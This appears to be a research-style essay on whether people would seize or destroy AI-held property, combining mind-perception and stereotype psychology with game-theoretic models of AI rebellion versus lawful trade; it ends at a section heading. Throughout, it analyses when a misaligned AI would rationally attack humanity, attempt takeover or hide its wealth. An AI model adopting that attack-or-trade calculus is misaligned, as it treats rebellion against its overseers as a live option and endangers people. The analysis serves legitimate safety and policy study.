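# Mind perception, dehumanization and hostility toward AI as an outgroup

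## The question and the ideas behind it

Mind perception is the judgement people make about how much another being can think, plan, feel and suffer, whether or not that judgement is correct. Dehumanization means seeing or treating people as less than fully human. Psychologists use both ideas to explain how people treat one another, especially an outgroup, a set of others they see as "them" rather than "us". Conversational AI has given the ideas a new use. People may come to see AI systems as an alien group, and those systems may come to control money and equipment. Hostile majorities have often dispossessed human minorities, and the question is whether it would be easier to seize or destroy wealth that AI systems hold.

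### Earning instead of seizing

The question grows out of a dispute in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Many people in the field fear that an AI whose goals differ from its makers' intentions would try to take control by force, because control helps with almost any goal. Others point out that money also helps with almost any goal, and that earning it is far less dangerous than a coup. The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), where he argued that if robots get what they want mainly by trading, under a law that both sides accept, people need not care much exactly what the robots want.

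Matthew Barnett's *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (2024) sets out the argument most clearly. Take an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, the field's standard example of a goal nobody would share. It can work for a wage and buy paperclips. If it is far more skilled than its rivals, it earns more, so even great ability gives it no special reason to rebel. A takeover can fail if the plan leaks, which becomes more likely with each added ally. War also wastes resources that trade would have preserved. An AI with no goodwill toward people might therefore still achieve its goals best by obeying the law.

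*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, adds that owning property gives an AI a reason not to revolt, since it could lose its savings. In an interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, said the rights would cover wages, stocks, land and bonds. Assadi said they would make sense only for AIs with fairly consistent goals, which in Assadi's view the models of the time did not have.

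Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives an example of how little such an AI would accept instead of rebelling. The AI values wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which rises quickly at first and never passes 1. It thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing, so rebellion is worth about 0.5. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour a promise to pay it *x* dollars, so cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)). Cooperation is worth more once *x* passes 100 × ln 51, or about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. An AI that valued every extra dollar equally would require more than half the universe, even if it trusted the offer completely.

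Some writers doubt that AI goals would be so modest. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that more money usually serves a goal better, so a goal-driven system might pursue enormous wealth and be hard to satisfy, though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Even *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, which favours giving AIs what they want when doing so takes few resources, concedes that the method stops working once such AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity. *Won't AIs need the rule of law*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a different objection, that AIs could honour one another's property and ignore ours, just as nobody thinks a man a thief for taking eggs from his hen.

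The hen also illustrates the opposite danger, that people could respect each other's property and still take an AI's. The case for lawful earning would then lose its basis. In Forethought's example, the AI cooperates only if it thinks payment is likelier than successful rebellion. If the chance of payment drops to 50%, no sum is large enough, because any payment is worth less than 1 to the AI, and half of that is less than the 0.5 it expects from rebelling. Confiscating the money later has much the same effect as never paying it.

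AI-held assets are the money, property or equipment that an AI controls in fact or would own in law. Suppose they face a 2% chance of total loss each year. The chance that they last 20 years is then 0.98^20, or about 0.67. If the yearly risk is 10%, the chance falls to 0.90^20, or about 0.12. For an AI that is saving toward something 20 years away and gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success, the break-even risk is about 3.4% a year. A payment can keep the peace if the yearly risk is lower than that, but no payment can if it is higher.

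That calculation depends heavily on both assumptions. An AI that spends its wages within the month hardly faces the problem, and one that gives its rebellion a 5% chance of success would still prefer to save if it had a 12% chance of keeping its savings. A constant yearly risk is also a simplification, since a group may keep its property for decades and then lose everything in one bad year. Every owner runs some risk of expropriation (the taking of property by law or force without fair payment), so the question is whether an AI would run a higher risk than other owners do.

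### Why the comparison is with minorities

Barnett takes reassurance from the example of retired people, who are physically defenceless and often well off, yet nobody proposes to strip them of their savings. But most people have elderly relatives and expect to grow old themselves, whereas members of a majority do not expect to become members of a minority. One reader replied to Barnett that ethnic differences alone have been enough to produce racism and caste systems. Prosperous minorities are therefore a harder test of the argument. They had visible wealth, their neighbours profited from trading with them, and they often lacked the numbers to defend themselves by voting or by force. An AI with a bank balance might be in a similar position. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described AIs as "immigrants", according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation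 on AI and Humanity*, and asked whether countries would recognise them as persons who can hold property and file lawsuits.

The comparison between AIs and persecuted minorities is weakest on whether the target can suffer, and most of the psychology bears on this point. The minorities were human beings, and their persecutors had every reason to know that they could suffer, but many people think that an AI cannot.

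### Two kinds of mind

People do not rank minds on a single scale from none to full. The main evidence is a web survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. It used 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, the respondent, and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered a single capacity, such as feeling pain. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of that capacity. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys on 18 capacities and a handful of personal judgements. They then ran a factor analysis to find which capacities rose and fell together from one character to the next.

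The capacities fell into two clusters. The first, which the researchers named experience, covers capacities to feel, such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and six others, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. The second, agency, covers the capacity to plan, choose and act, along with self-control, memory and a sense of right and wrong, and accounted for 8%. Babies were rated high on experience and low on agency, God low on experience and high on agency, and ordinary adults high on both. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) summarizes the robot's ratings as moderate agency and low experience. Econlib (2017), reading the original chart, put the robot's experience "virtually at 0".

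Kismet could babble and make faces but could not hold a conversation, so its score is a baseline from before chatbots. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) still describes the usual view of AIs in the same way, as having moderate agency and little experience. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, used the same two dimensions. It asked people to rate the AI systems they use from 0 to 100 on planning and self-control, to measure agency, and on pain and pleasure, to measure experience.

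The two dimensions go with different moral judgements. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with experience (0.22). When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the pattern reversed, with 0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency. Kurt Gray told the Harvard Gazette, in *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007), that with experience comes "a suite of inalienable rights". People would then readily blame a being with agency but no experience, and feel little reluctance to hurt it.

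That is suggestive for AI, but it is far from a finding about property. The correlations rest on only 13 characters. The personal judgements covered liking, happiness, harm, punishment, destruction and having a soul, but not a character's possessions. The wish to save a character from destruction correlated with both dimensions, so an AI might gain a little protection just from being seen as a capable planner.

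Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called it premature to conclude that people think of mental life as having just these two parts, and proposed three, body, heart and mind. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that studies have found one, two or three dimensions. The two-part and three-part schemes roughly agree that people can think a thing clever without thinking that it feels, and for the question of AI property this matters more than the exact number of dimensions.

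People would not necessarily warm to an AI they believed could feel, either. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, gave 45 people a description of a supercomputer. Some read that it could plan and control itself, others that it could feel hunger and fear, and the rest that it was like an ordinary computer but more powerful. On a five-point scale of unease, the feeling computer scored 3.27, the planning one 1.36 and the ordinary one 1.22. The sample was very small and the computer was imaginary, but people were more uneasy when they read that it could feel, and that unease is a poor basis for respecting an AI's savings.

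Moral concern goes a step beyond mind perception. It is the weight people give to a being's interests when they decide what they may do to it. Someone might accept that an AI can feel and still give it less moral concern because it is made of silicon rather than living tissue, an attitude known as substratism.

### Why "dehumanization" fits AI badly

*Dehumanization* (2006), by the psychologist Nick Haslam, distinguishes two ways of denying people their humanity. The first denies them traits that set humans apart from animals, such as refinement or reason, and so likens them to animals. The second denies them traits that are part of human nature, such as warmth and emotion, and likens them to objects or automata.

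Neither transfers easily to AI. Calling a person a machine is an insult because it is false, but calling an AI a machine is accurate and takes nothing away from it. One family of theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines dehumanizing as treating someone in a way that harms or diminishes their humanity, and an AI has no humanity to diminish. The matching term for AI is denial of mind, which means refusing to credit it with thought or feeling. Someone who dehumanizes a human being is making a mistake, whereas someone who denies that an AI feels may be right. Experiments on dehumanization therefore show what can happen when people think a victim lacks feeling, but they leave open whether it takes any hostility to think that about a machine.

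### Four different acts

"Taking from AI" can mean several things, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

Taking an AI's money makes the taker richer, so a person could do it out of greed without disliking AI at all. Psychologists call violence instrumental when it is a means to some other gain, and theft is a means to gain in the same way.

Destroying an AI's equipment, such as its servers or robots, makes no one any money. The motive is more likely to be anger, fear, or a belief that the target deserves it, which is characteristic of moral violence. The equipment currently belongs to a person or company, so the legal victim is the owner rather than the AI.

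A person could consistently protect an AI's property and still be willing to switch the AI off, since switching it off can leave its money untouched. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might lose little from being switched off if a trust went on buying paperclips in its place, but it would lose a great deal if it kept running with no money. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as corporations do. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, explains why a right not to be switched off would do less for peace. Any security the right gave the AI would take some control away from people, so the AI would have good reason to doubt that they would respect it.

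People can want to take wealth from the company that runs an AI without having any opinion about AI minds. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warning that billionaires who refuse a good tax on AI wealth will get "a bad version designed by a mob". The target here is rich people and their firms. A firm has legal personhood, the status that lets a human or a corporation own property, make contracts and sue, so it can defend its assets in court. If all of an AI's assets were held in the firm's name, the AI would share both the firm's losses and its legal protection.

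### Three views

One view is that property owned by AI would be easier to take than a minority's, because people who think the owner cannot suffer would feel little guilt. A second is that people would resent AI as a rival. AI would become an envied outgroup, seen as capable but not friendly, and its success would draw anger as well as respect. A third is that AI property would be no easier to take, because human owners, courts and a general fear of insecure property would hinder it.

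Much depends on how people see AI and behave toward it. They may see more mind in today's AI than they saw in Kismet, and they may or may not care. If they deny that AI has a mind, they might steal from it and destroy it, or they might only be indifferent to it. They might exploit a cooperative machine more readily than a cooperative person, which researchers call algorithm exploitation. Or they might merely prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better (algorithm aversion), which is much milder than theft. The slurs and attacks recorded so far could express hatred of AI or anger at the companies behind it. It is also unsettled whether the law, and the public that shapes it, would let an AI own anything.

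## The case that AI property would be easier to take

The argument for easier seizure has four steps.

1. People see little feeling in AI.
2. Harm to something that cannot feel seems to have no victim, so it brings little guilt.
3. Nobody objects on the owner's behalf, because an AI has no grieving family, no foreign state behind it and no co-religionists abroad.
4. Seizure and deletion can pass as regulation or routine maintenance, so the taking need not look like theft.

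No single author makes the whole argument. The survey by Gray and colleagues supports the first step and part of the second, but the move from hurting a thing to robbing it goes beyond the survey. The claim that AIs would lack defenders is inferred from a comparison with human minorities. The point about regulation and maintenance draws on passing remarks in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which is about war between people and AIs.

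The first two steps are empirical. Surveys can measure how much people now think AI can feel, and experiments can test whether people who think it can't feel are more willing to steal from it. The closest evidence comes from experiments on algorithm exploitation.

Guilt may matter less than this argument assumes. Salib and Goldstein point out that factory farming is legal and common although many animals can suffer, and that many consumers will pay little to prevent that suffering. If pigs get so little protection despite their obvious suffering, an AI might be hardly safer if people believed it could feel. Substratism could weaken its protection further.

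Pigs also came up when Assadi discussed AI property on the podcast AXRP. Assadi thinks people don't rob one another because they fear being robbed next. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that people should then spare pigs so that stronger AIs will one day spare people, but people don't spare pigs. Assadi replied that pigs cannot respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never considered how a future AI might treat them. The first point favors respecting the property of a law-abiding AI, which can reciprocate by paying its debts.

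Having harmed nobody helps an AI less if the public does not distinguish it from dangerous AIs. Salib and Goldstein expect that if an AI harmed a company's chief executive or tried to escape, a wide range of people, including officials, would side with the company. An AI that had harmed nobody might find more allies, starting with the people it owed money, but whether anyone would speak up for it is an empirical question.

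Under present law, nobody needs a pretext to take an AI's property. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Salib says that if OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, emptied the wallet of GPT-6 (then a future model), the coins would by default already belong to Altman. Deleting an AI is just as ordinary, since software companies retire old versions all the time.

Once the law lets AIs own property, a pretext for taking it becomes useful. Salib and Goldstein mention a tax so heavy that an AI's property rights become trivial, and they imagine a company that may not delete a model and so gives nearly all its computers to a successor model. Their own plan for regulating AIs could supply another pretext. They would punish an AI that built up its power illegally according to how much the offence helped it, even if it had harmed nobody. They accept that such penalties would look severe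 if applied to humans, and they warn against taking them too far, but a government that wanted an AI's savings could still call the confiscation a safety penalty. How far it would get depends on courts and statutes, and some US states already deny AI legal personhood.

### A game of attack and restraint

Salib and Goldstein's model is the most exact account of why an AI's property might matter to peace. It covers AIs that have goals partly in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and are moderately powerful. Such an AI might escape or defeat human control, but it might also lose everything in the attempt.

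The model treats all people as one player and all AIs as another, as models of war often treat whole states. Each player can attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting an AI down, retraining it to have different goals or taking total control of it. AIs attack by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Both sides have reason to make an attack permanent, since a partly defeated opponent can strike back.

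| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000; people 1,000 | AIs 5,000; people 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0; people 5,000 | AIs 3,000; people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs whatever people do, so it is their dominant strategy. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

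Only the order of the numbers matters here. It reflects four assumptions: a winner gains the resources the loser would have used, fighting destroys some of the world's wealth, attacking is better than having to defend, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most.

Current law pushes both players toward the bad outcome. An AI is its company's property, and a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have a replacement that shares 80%. The law lets the company make the switch, and the police would enforce its right to do so. The AI cannot lawfully keep a wage or buy computing time for its own projects. Threatening to punish it adds no deterrence, because it already expects deletion.

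A right not to be deleted seems like the obvious remedy, and it works with one set of numbers. People may still make the AI work for them, but they must treat it somewhat better, so an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. Both prefer this to their alternatives, since the AI would get 1,000 from fighting and people would get 3,000 from leaving it alone.

Then Salib and Goldstein lower the reward for a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 3,999, which leaves the two sides only 3,999 to divide. The AI needs at least 1,000 to obey and people need at least 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, so no division satisfies both. The right would also leave people worse off, so the AI could not count on keeping it.

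### What a contract changes

Trade, by contrast, can leave both sides better off, so Salib and Goldstein prefer the rights to contract, own property and sue. Suppose an AI agrees to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, in a single deal with no enforceable contract. If both sides perform, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If people take the design and withhold the computing time, they get 5 and the AI gets 0. People do better by withholding the computing time whether the AI delivers (5 rather than 3) or not (1 rather than 0). The AI has the same reason not to deliver, so the deal never happens.

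If the AI can sue, a court makes people pay when they refuse to pay for what it delivered, and each side ends up with 2 after legal costs. If the AI delivers, people now get 3 by paying and 2 by not paying. If it doesn't deliver, they get 2 by paying and 1 by not paying. Delivering is likewise better for the AI whatever people do, so the trade goes through.

The right to contract depends on the other two rights. If anyone could confiscate the AI's earnings, it would have no reason to earn them. If people could destroy its equipment with impunity, they could threaten it instead of paying it.

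A deal earns each side only 3, while a successful surprise attack earns the attacker 5,000. But an attack ends the game, and trade can continue. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, more than the payoff from attacking. Trade has this advantage only if neither side can foresee a last deal. If both players know when trade will end, they have reason to attack then, and therefore just before then, and so on back to the present.

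Salib and Goldstein argue that people could stay useful to very capable AIs. An AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might still hire people to look after its servers, because doing the repairs itself would leave it less time to find primes. But protecting an AI's savings from people requires that people keep gaining from the AI. An obsolete model with a large bank balance would be the most vulnerable, since people would lose little future trade by robbing it.

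### Whether people would keep the promise

The three rights protect an AI only as long as people honour them, and they would have little public support at first. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay that favours such rights, says the idea is likely to be very unpopular. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that people can abandon rights they have granted. If AIs expect that to happen, both sides return to the original game, where attacking is advantageous.

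Their numbers can be used to estimate how much hostility the promise would survive. Suppose people have the same chance of breaking the agreement in every round, and the AI gets nothing more once they do. An AI that earns 3 a round can expect a total of 3 divided by that chance. That total exceeds the 5,000 from a surprise attack only if the chance is below 0.06% a round, or one in 1,667.

How long the promise must last depends on the length of a round, which the article does not fix. If people and AIs choose afresh each day, as Salib described it to Filan, the promise must last about four and a half years on average. If they choose once a month, it must last about 139 years. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. With a constant risk of betrayal, that is true only below the threshold, because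 above it no number of rounds is enough. The payoffs are invented, so neither figure is a forecast, but any version of the game with a constant risk and a fixed gain per deal has such a threshold.

Initial mistrust also matters. Even with all three rights in place, the game has two stable outcomes, because each side wants to trade if the other will trade and to attack if the other will attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI that sees a 50% chance of people trading expects 3,000 from either choice, so at 40% it attacks. Salib and Goldstein answer that the gains from trade would be far larger. If trade were worth 50,000, the AI would trade if it saw more than about a 2.2% chance of people trading. A hostile public therefore undermines trade both by making betrayal more likely and by shortening the period over which the gains can build up.

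Salib and Goldstein's main reply is that the promise does not depend on affection. They doubt that people would give up much out of kindness to AIs, but people who keep the promise also gain from trade. They compare AIs to foreign companies and immigrants, who often cannot vote but whom few governments tax to ruin, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. The comparison is weakened because foreign companies and immigrants usually have a home government that can complain or retaliate, and an AI has none.

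They also cite evidence that trade itself reduces hostility. Saumitra Jha found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they concern human groups, and it is unknown whether trade would soften people's feelings toward a machine.

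People have also acted on hostility even when it hurt trade. Salib and Goldstein give an example in their own footnotes, quoting the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition. The Inquisition confiscated the assets of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants could not collect debts owed by its prisoners, so they grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese traders at all. The king and the nobility could do little to stop the Inquisition.

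Guive Assadi gives another example, a federal policy under which the Cherokees took up modern farming and needed less land. In Assadi's account, the policy was working when President Andrew Jackson went back on it, partly from racist ideology and partly because the government lacked the police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then found American offers harder to believe, and costly wars got worse. In both cases the country as a whole lost by breaking its commitments, and the prospect of that loss did not prevent it from doing so.

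Salib gave part of an explanation when he told Filan that wars sometimes happen because a leader gains from a conflict that hurts the country. A politician who wins votes by attacking AI wealth would be in that position. The game leaves out such politicians because it treats people as a single player with one set of payoffs. It also has no move for taking half of an AI's savings and letting it go on working. People can break one contract, attack outright or keep trading, and a special tax on AI wealth falls somewhere between these.

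Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. People could still force such weak AIs to work without pay, so choosing to pay them would be a costly and therefore believable sign of good faith. Laws are also slow to change, and judges and police mostly follow them as written, which would give AIs some protection from passing anger.

Property rights would protect AIs much less after a disaster. To reassure readers who fear that early rights could never be undone, Salib and Goldstein imagine that some AIs try to overthrow humanity and fail. They expect the public to unite against sharing the world with AIs, and AI rights not to stop it. They also argue that overriding these rights would carry lower moral stakes than overriding a human's, since people would have granted them for the sake of human safety. An AI that had obeyed every law could therefore lose its savings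 because of what another AI had done.

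## The case that AI would be resented as a powerful rival group

The second view of AI property starts from fear of what AIs can do. That fear could lead the public to take an obedient AI's savings after another AI rebelled, even if people had no opinion about whether AIs feel. On this view, people would see AI as having plenty of ability but little goodwill, and would treat it as majorities have often treated successful minorities, trading with it in good times and turning on it in bad ones.

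### Warmth and competence

This view draws on the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues introduced in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002). According to the model, people judge a group as they would a stranger, by whether it means well and whether it can act on its intentions. Warmth is the judgement about intentions and covers traits such as friendliness and trustworthiness. Competence is the judgement about ability and covers skill and intelligence.

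Fiske and colleagues found that many stereotypes were mixed, whereas psychologists had usually treated prejudice as plain dislike. Participants in nine varied samples rated groups defined by gender, ethnicity, class, age or disability. They saw the elderly as warm but not very competent, and the rich as competent but cold.

A group's place in society largely predicts its stereotype. High-status groups seem competent, and groups that compete with the mainstream seem cold. When a group's position changes, its stereotype changes too. *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) gives the example of Chinese immigrants to the United States. Americans saw the railway labourers of the nineteenth century as neither able nor trustworthy. They saw the engineers and entrepreneurs who came later as almost too able, but still not warm.

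Cuddy and colleagues sort the emotions and behaviour that go with each stereotype as follows.

| How people see the group | American examples | Typical emotion | Expected treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | the middle class, students | admiration | help and cooperation |
| Warm but not competent | elderly and disabled people | pity | help, but also neglect |
| Competent but not warm | rich people, Jews, Asian Americans | envy | cooperation when it is convenient, but also attack |
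| Neither | homeless people, welfare recipients | contempt | attack and neglect |

Seeing a group as competent does not protect it from resentment. Cuddy and colleagues describe experiments by Maddux and others in which people read about an unnamed group with good qualities. When the group seemed to threaten their own prospects, people felt worse about it if those qualities were ones Americans usually attribute to Asian Americans than if they were other good qualities.

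### From envy to attack

The last column of the table comes from *The BIAS Map* (2007), by the same three psychologists. BIAS stands for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes". Perceived warmth affects whether people help a group or attack it, and perceived competence affects whether they work with it or exclude it. People therefore work with an envied group because it is useful, but they are also ready to harm it because they doubt its intentions.

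Cuddy and colleagues argue that majorities tolerate envied groups in stable times and attack them when society breaks down. Their examples include Jews in Nazi Germany, Armenians in the Ottoman Empire and Tutsi in Rwanda.

Their explanation, which Glick developed, is that when an economy collapses, people look for a group to blame that seems both hostile and powerful enough to have caused it. That is why conspiracy theories so often accompany this kind of prejudice, and why Nazi propaganda exaggerated the power of Jews. Few Germans protested on behalf of the Jews, but when the Nazis killed disabled and mentally ill people, whom the public pitied, the outcry was strong enough that the regime halted the programme, at least officially.

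AI would be a convincing target for blame. The charge that Jews had engineered Germany's defeat in the First World War was false, but AI systems could put many people out of work. A politician who blamed them for a slump might be partly right, which would make the accusation harder to rebut.

The evidence that envy leads to attack is weaker than the history suggests. In a telephone survey, 571 American adults each rated four out of 20 social groups on how Americans see and treat them. Across the 20 groups, contempt correlated very strongly with attack (0.93). Envy's correlation with attack was only 0.22, which was not statistically significant across so few groups, though a similar correlation (0.21) was significant across individual answers. Envy correlated more strongly with cooperation (0.57).

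A further study found that anger fully explained the link between envy and attack. Envy alone may therefore lead only to grudging trade until something makes people angry. In an experiment with students and an invented immigrant group, envy increased the expected harm, but its effects were smaller than those of contempt or admiration.

Participants in these studies answered questions about attacking and fighting, not confiscation. The historical cases are also a biased sample, because Cuddy and colleagues list envied groups that suffered mass killing but do not count those that came through a crisis unharmed.

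### Where AI falls on the map

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, ran nine online studies with a total of 3,300 people. The studies covered systems such as the voice assistant Siri, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, so the results predate the widespread use of chatbots.

In one study, 99 people wrote down their impressions of AI systems. About 9.4% of what they wrote concerned warmth and 10.7% concerned competence, higher shares than for most other qualities. People therefore think about AI in terms of warmth and competence, though these percentages don't show whether they rated it high or low on either.

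McKee and colleagues also found that people saw AI systems as warmer when the systems' interests matched their own, and as more competent when the systems ran without human direction. An AI with its own bank account would run largely without direction and spend its money on its own goals. If these results carry over, owning property would make the AI seem more competent and, unless people shared its goals, colder. Property rights meant to keep AI peaceful could therefore lead people to see it as competent but cold, like the groups they envy.

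People do not yet seem to resent today's chatbots as powerful rivals. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Enthusiasm and Perceived Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that people rated these models about as warm as other humans and significantly more competent, a combination closer to admiration than to envy. They suggest that people assume the models have no self, so all their ability serves the user. An AI that was saving for a goal of its own would break that assumption.

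Greater ability may also make AI seem less warm. *The silicon service spectrum* compared chatbots of differing ability and found that people tended to see the moderately competent ones as warmer than the most and least competent ones.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, tested how people respond to an AI they believe is out for itself. They gave each person in a representative sample of 400 Americans ten tokens worth a penny each. Participants could send any number of tokens to another player, who would receive three times as many and could return any amount. Some participants read that the other player was human and others that it was an AI. The description also called the player either a partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent who wanted what was best for itself, and rated its skill at the game as 1 or 10 out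 of 10.

People sent a well-meaning partner almost the same number of tokens whether it was a human (6.31) or an AI (6.32). They sent a self-interested human opponent 4.85 tokens but a self-interested AI 3.47, or 28% less. People therefore seem to forgive selfishness less readily in an AI. Samson and Zaleskiewicz suspect that a selfish AI reminds people of fears that AI will turn on humanity, but they did not measure those fears.

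One result fits the rival view badly. If ability makes a cold AI more alarming, people should have trusted the skilled, selfish AI least. Instead, skilled players received slightly more tokens overall, and the researchers found no sign that this differed for AIs or for selfish players. The game also measures refusal to trust, at a cost of a few pence, which is very different from taking what an AI already owns.

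### Threats to jobs and threats to identity

Intergroup threat theory, which grew out of work by the psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan, helps explain why people might see AI as a rival. It distinguishes realistic threats, to a group's jobs, safety or resources, from symbolic threats, to its values and identity. Someone who fears losing a job to an AI feels a realistic threat, while an illustrator who still has plenty of work but believes art means less once a machine can make it feels a symbolic one.

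Realistic threats matter more than symbolic ones for whether people would confiscate AI's property, because people who believe that AI is taking their livelihood can present confiscation as getting it back. A symbolic threat gives people a reason to shun AI or ban it from some activities, but taking its money would do little to restore their sense of being special.

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can We Control It?*, showed people videos of robots presented as either autonomous or under human control. Those who saw the autonomous robots felt more threatened, both in their safety and resources and in their sense of human identity and uniqueness. They also felt more negative about robots in general and were more opposed to robotics research. An AI would need autonomy to earn and own things, so this is some of the best evidence for the rival view, although opposing research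 is a mild form of hostility.

Merely knowing that an AI made something has a narrower effect. In *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) showed 138 people, nearly all Italian, a nine-second video of a basketball going through a hoop. Half were told that a professional had filmed it and half that an AI had generated it. In the high-quality version, both groups saw the same clip.

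On seven-point scales, people who thought an AI had made the video reported more negative emotion (2.65 vs. 1.88) and a greater threat to human identity (4.20 vs. 3.53). Perceived realistic threat did not differ significantly. Visible mistakes in the video also made no significant difference, although an AI that makes mistakes ought to seem less like a competent rival.

People with stronger negative emotions tended to be more anxious about dealing with AI, and the anxious ones were less inclined to use it. Gabbiadini and colleagues measured all of this in one session, so they cannot show which feeling came first. The AI label had no significant overall effect on people's intention to use AI. A nine-second clip is a weak test of economic rivalry, but it produced discomfort with AI without any added fear for jobs, and that discomfort was linked to avoiding AI.

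### A common enemy

Minorities have sometimes survived because the majority was divided or because another group sided with them. AI might have less of this protection if its rise united people. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies, with 3,312 participants, that tested whether it would.

People who worried more about robot workers worried less about human outgroups. Reminding people of the robot workforce reduced their prejudice and made them more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives. In a simulated company, it led them to set more equal wages for members of their own group and other groups. The last two studies traced the effect to a stronger feeling that all humans belong together, which the researchers called panhumanism.

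Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found nearly the opposite in the same year, in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*. In survey data from the United States and Europe, people who worried more about automation were more hostile to immigrants. In an experiment about layoffs, automation led people to discriminate more against immigrant workers.

The two results are compatible if the threat means different things in different cases. Robots that seem alien may remind people of what they have in common, while robots that only make jobs scarcer may lead people to compete for the jobs that remain. If so, people might direct much of their anger about unemployment caused by AI at other people. But this explanation is a guess, because the two teams used different measures as well as different reminders.

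How far the machine surpasses people may matter too. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which people watched a robot dance expressively. Watching it made them see other humans as less human when the robot's other abilities were about human level, but as more human when those abilities were far beyond human. These experiments did not repeat Jackson, Castelo and Gray's, but they suggest that a superhuman AI would be more likely than today's systems to seem a separate kind of being, one that makes people feel alike by comparison.

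### How the predictions differ

If people rob AI because they resent it as a rival, the risk should come in bursts, so a long peaceful period would be weak evidence that AI property was safe. The risk should be fairly steady if they rob it because they think it cannot suffer, since AI seems no more able to suffer in good economic times than in bad.

The timing of the risk matters even when the average risk is the same. In an invented example, a crisis comes in one year out of 20, and in a crisis the public has a 40% chance of taking everything AIs own. The average risk is 2% a year, so an AI saving toward a goal 20 years away has about a 67% chance of keeping its savings that long, and it would rather save than attempt a rebellion with a 50% chance of success. When a crisis arrives, though, its chance of keeping the savings falls to 0.60 × 0.98^19, or about 41%, and it would rather rebel.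 An arrangement that works on average can therefore fail in its worst year, when people are also most afraid of AI.

Resentment would also likely have different victims. It would fall hardest on the richest and most capable AIs, and on those whose success was most visible. An obsolete model with modest savings is an easy target for people who think it feels nothing, but it is hardly a rival. An AI that expected resentment would have reason to hide its wealth, which would confirm the suspicion that AIs were scheming.

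Evidence that AI can suffer might protect it from people who would otherwise rob it without guilt. It would do less to reduce resentment, since people already know that members of envied groups have minds. Cuddy and colleagues describe brain-imaging work in which photographs of rich people and professionals activated an area involved in thinking about other minds and another associated with vigilance. Photographs of homeless people and drug addicts did not activate the first area. Brain activity is only a loose guide to thought, but this pattern is consistent with people watching their rivals closely and wondering what they are planning.

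Warmth might reduce resentment, for example if people could see that an AI's earnings also benefited them. Good conduct alone may earn less credit than it should. In another study that Cuddy and colleagues report, American students judged whether various acts showed a person's lasting character. They were less likely to attribute a friendly act to character when a rich person or a professional did it than when a student or an ordinary American did, and more likely to do so when the act was unfriendly. If people judged AIs the same way, they might see years of honoured contracts as strategy and a single fraud as a sign of what AIs are really like.

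### Whether AI counts as a group

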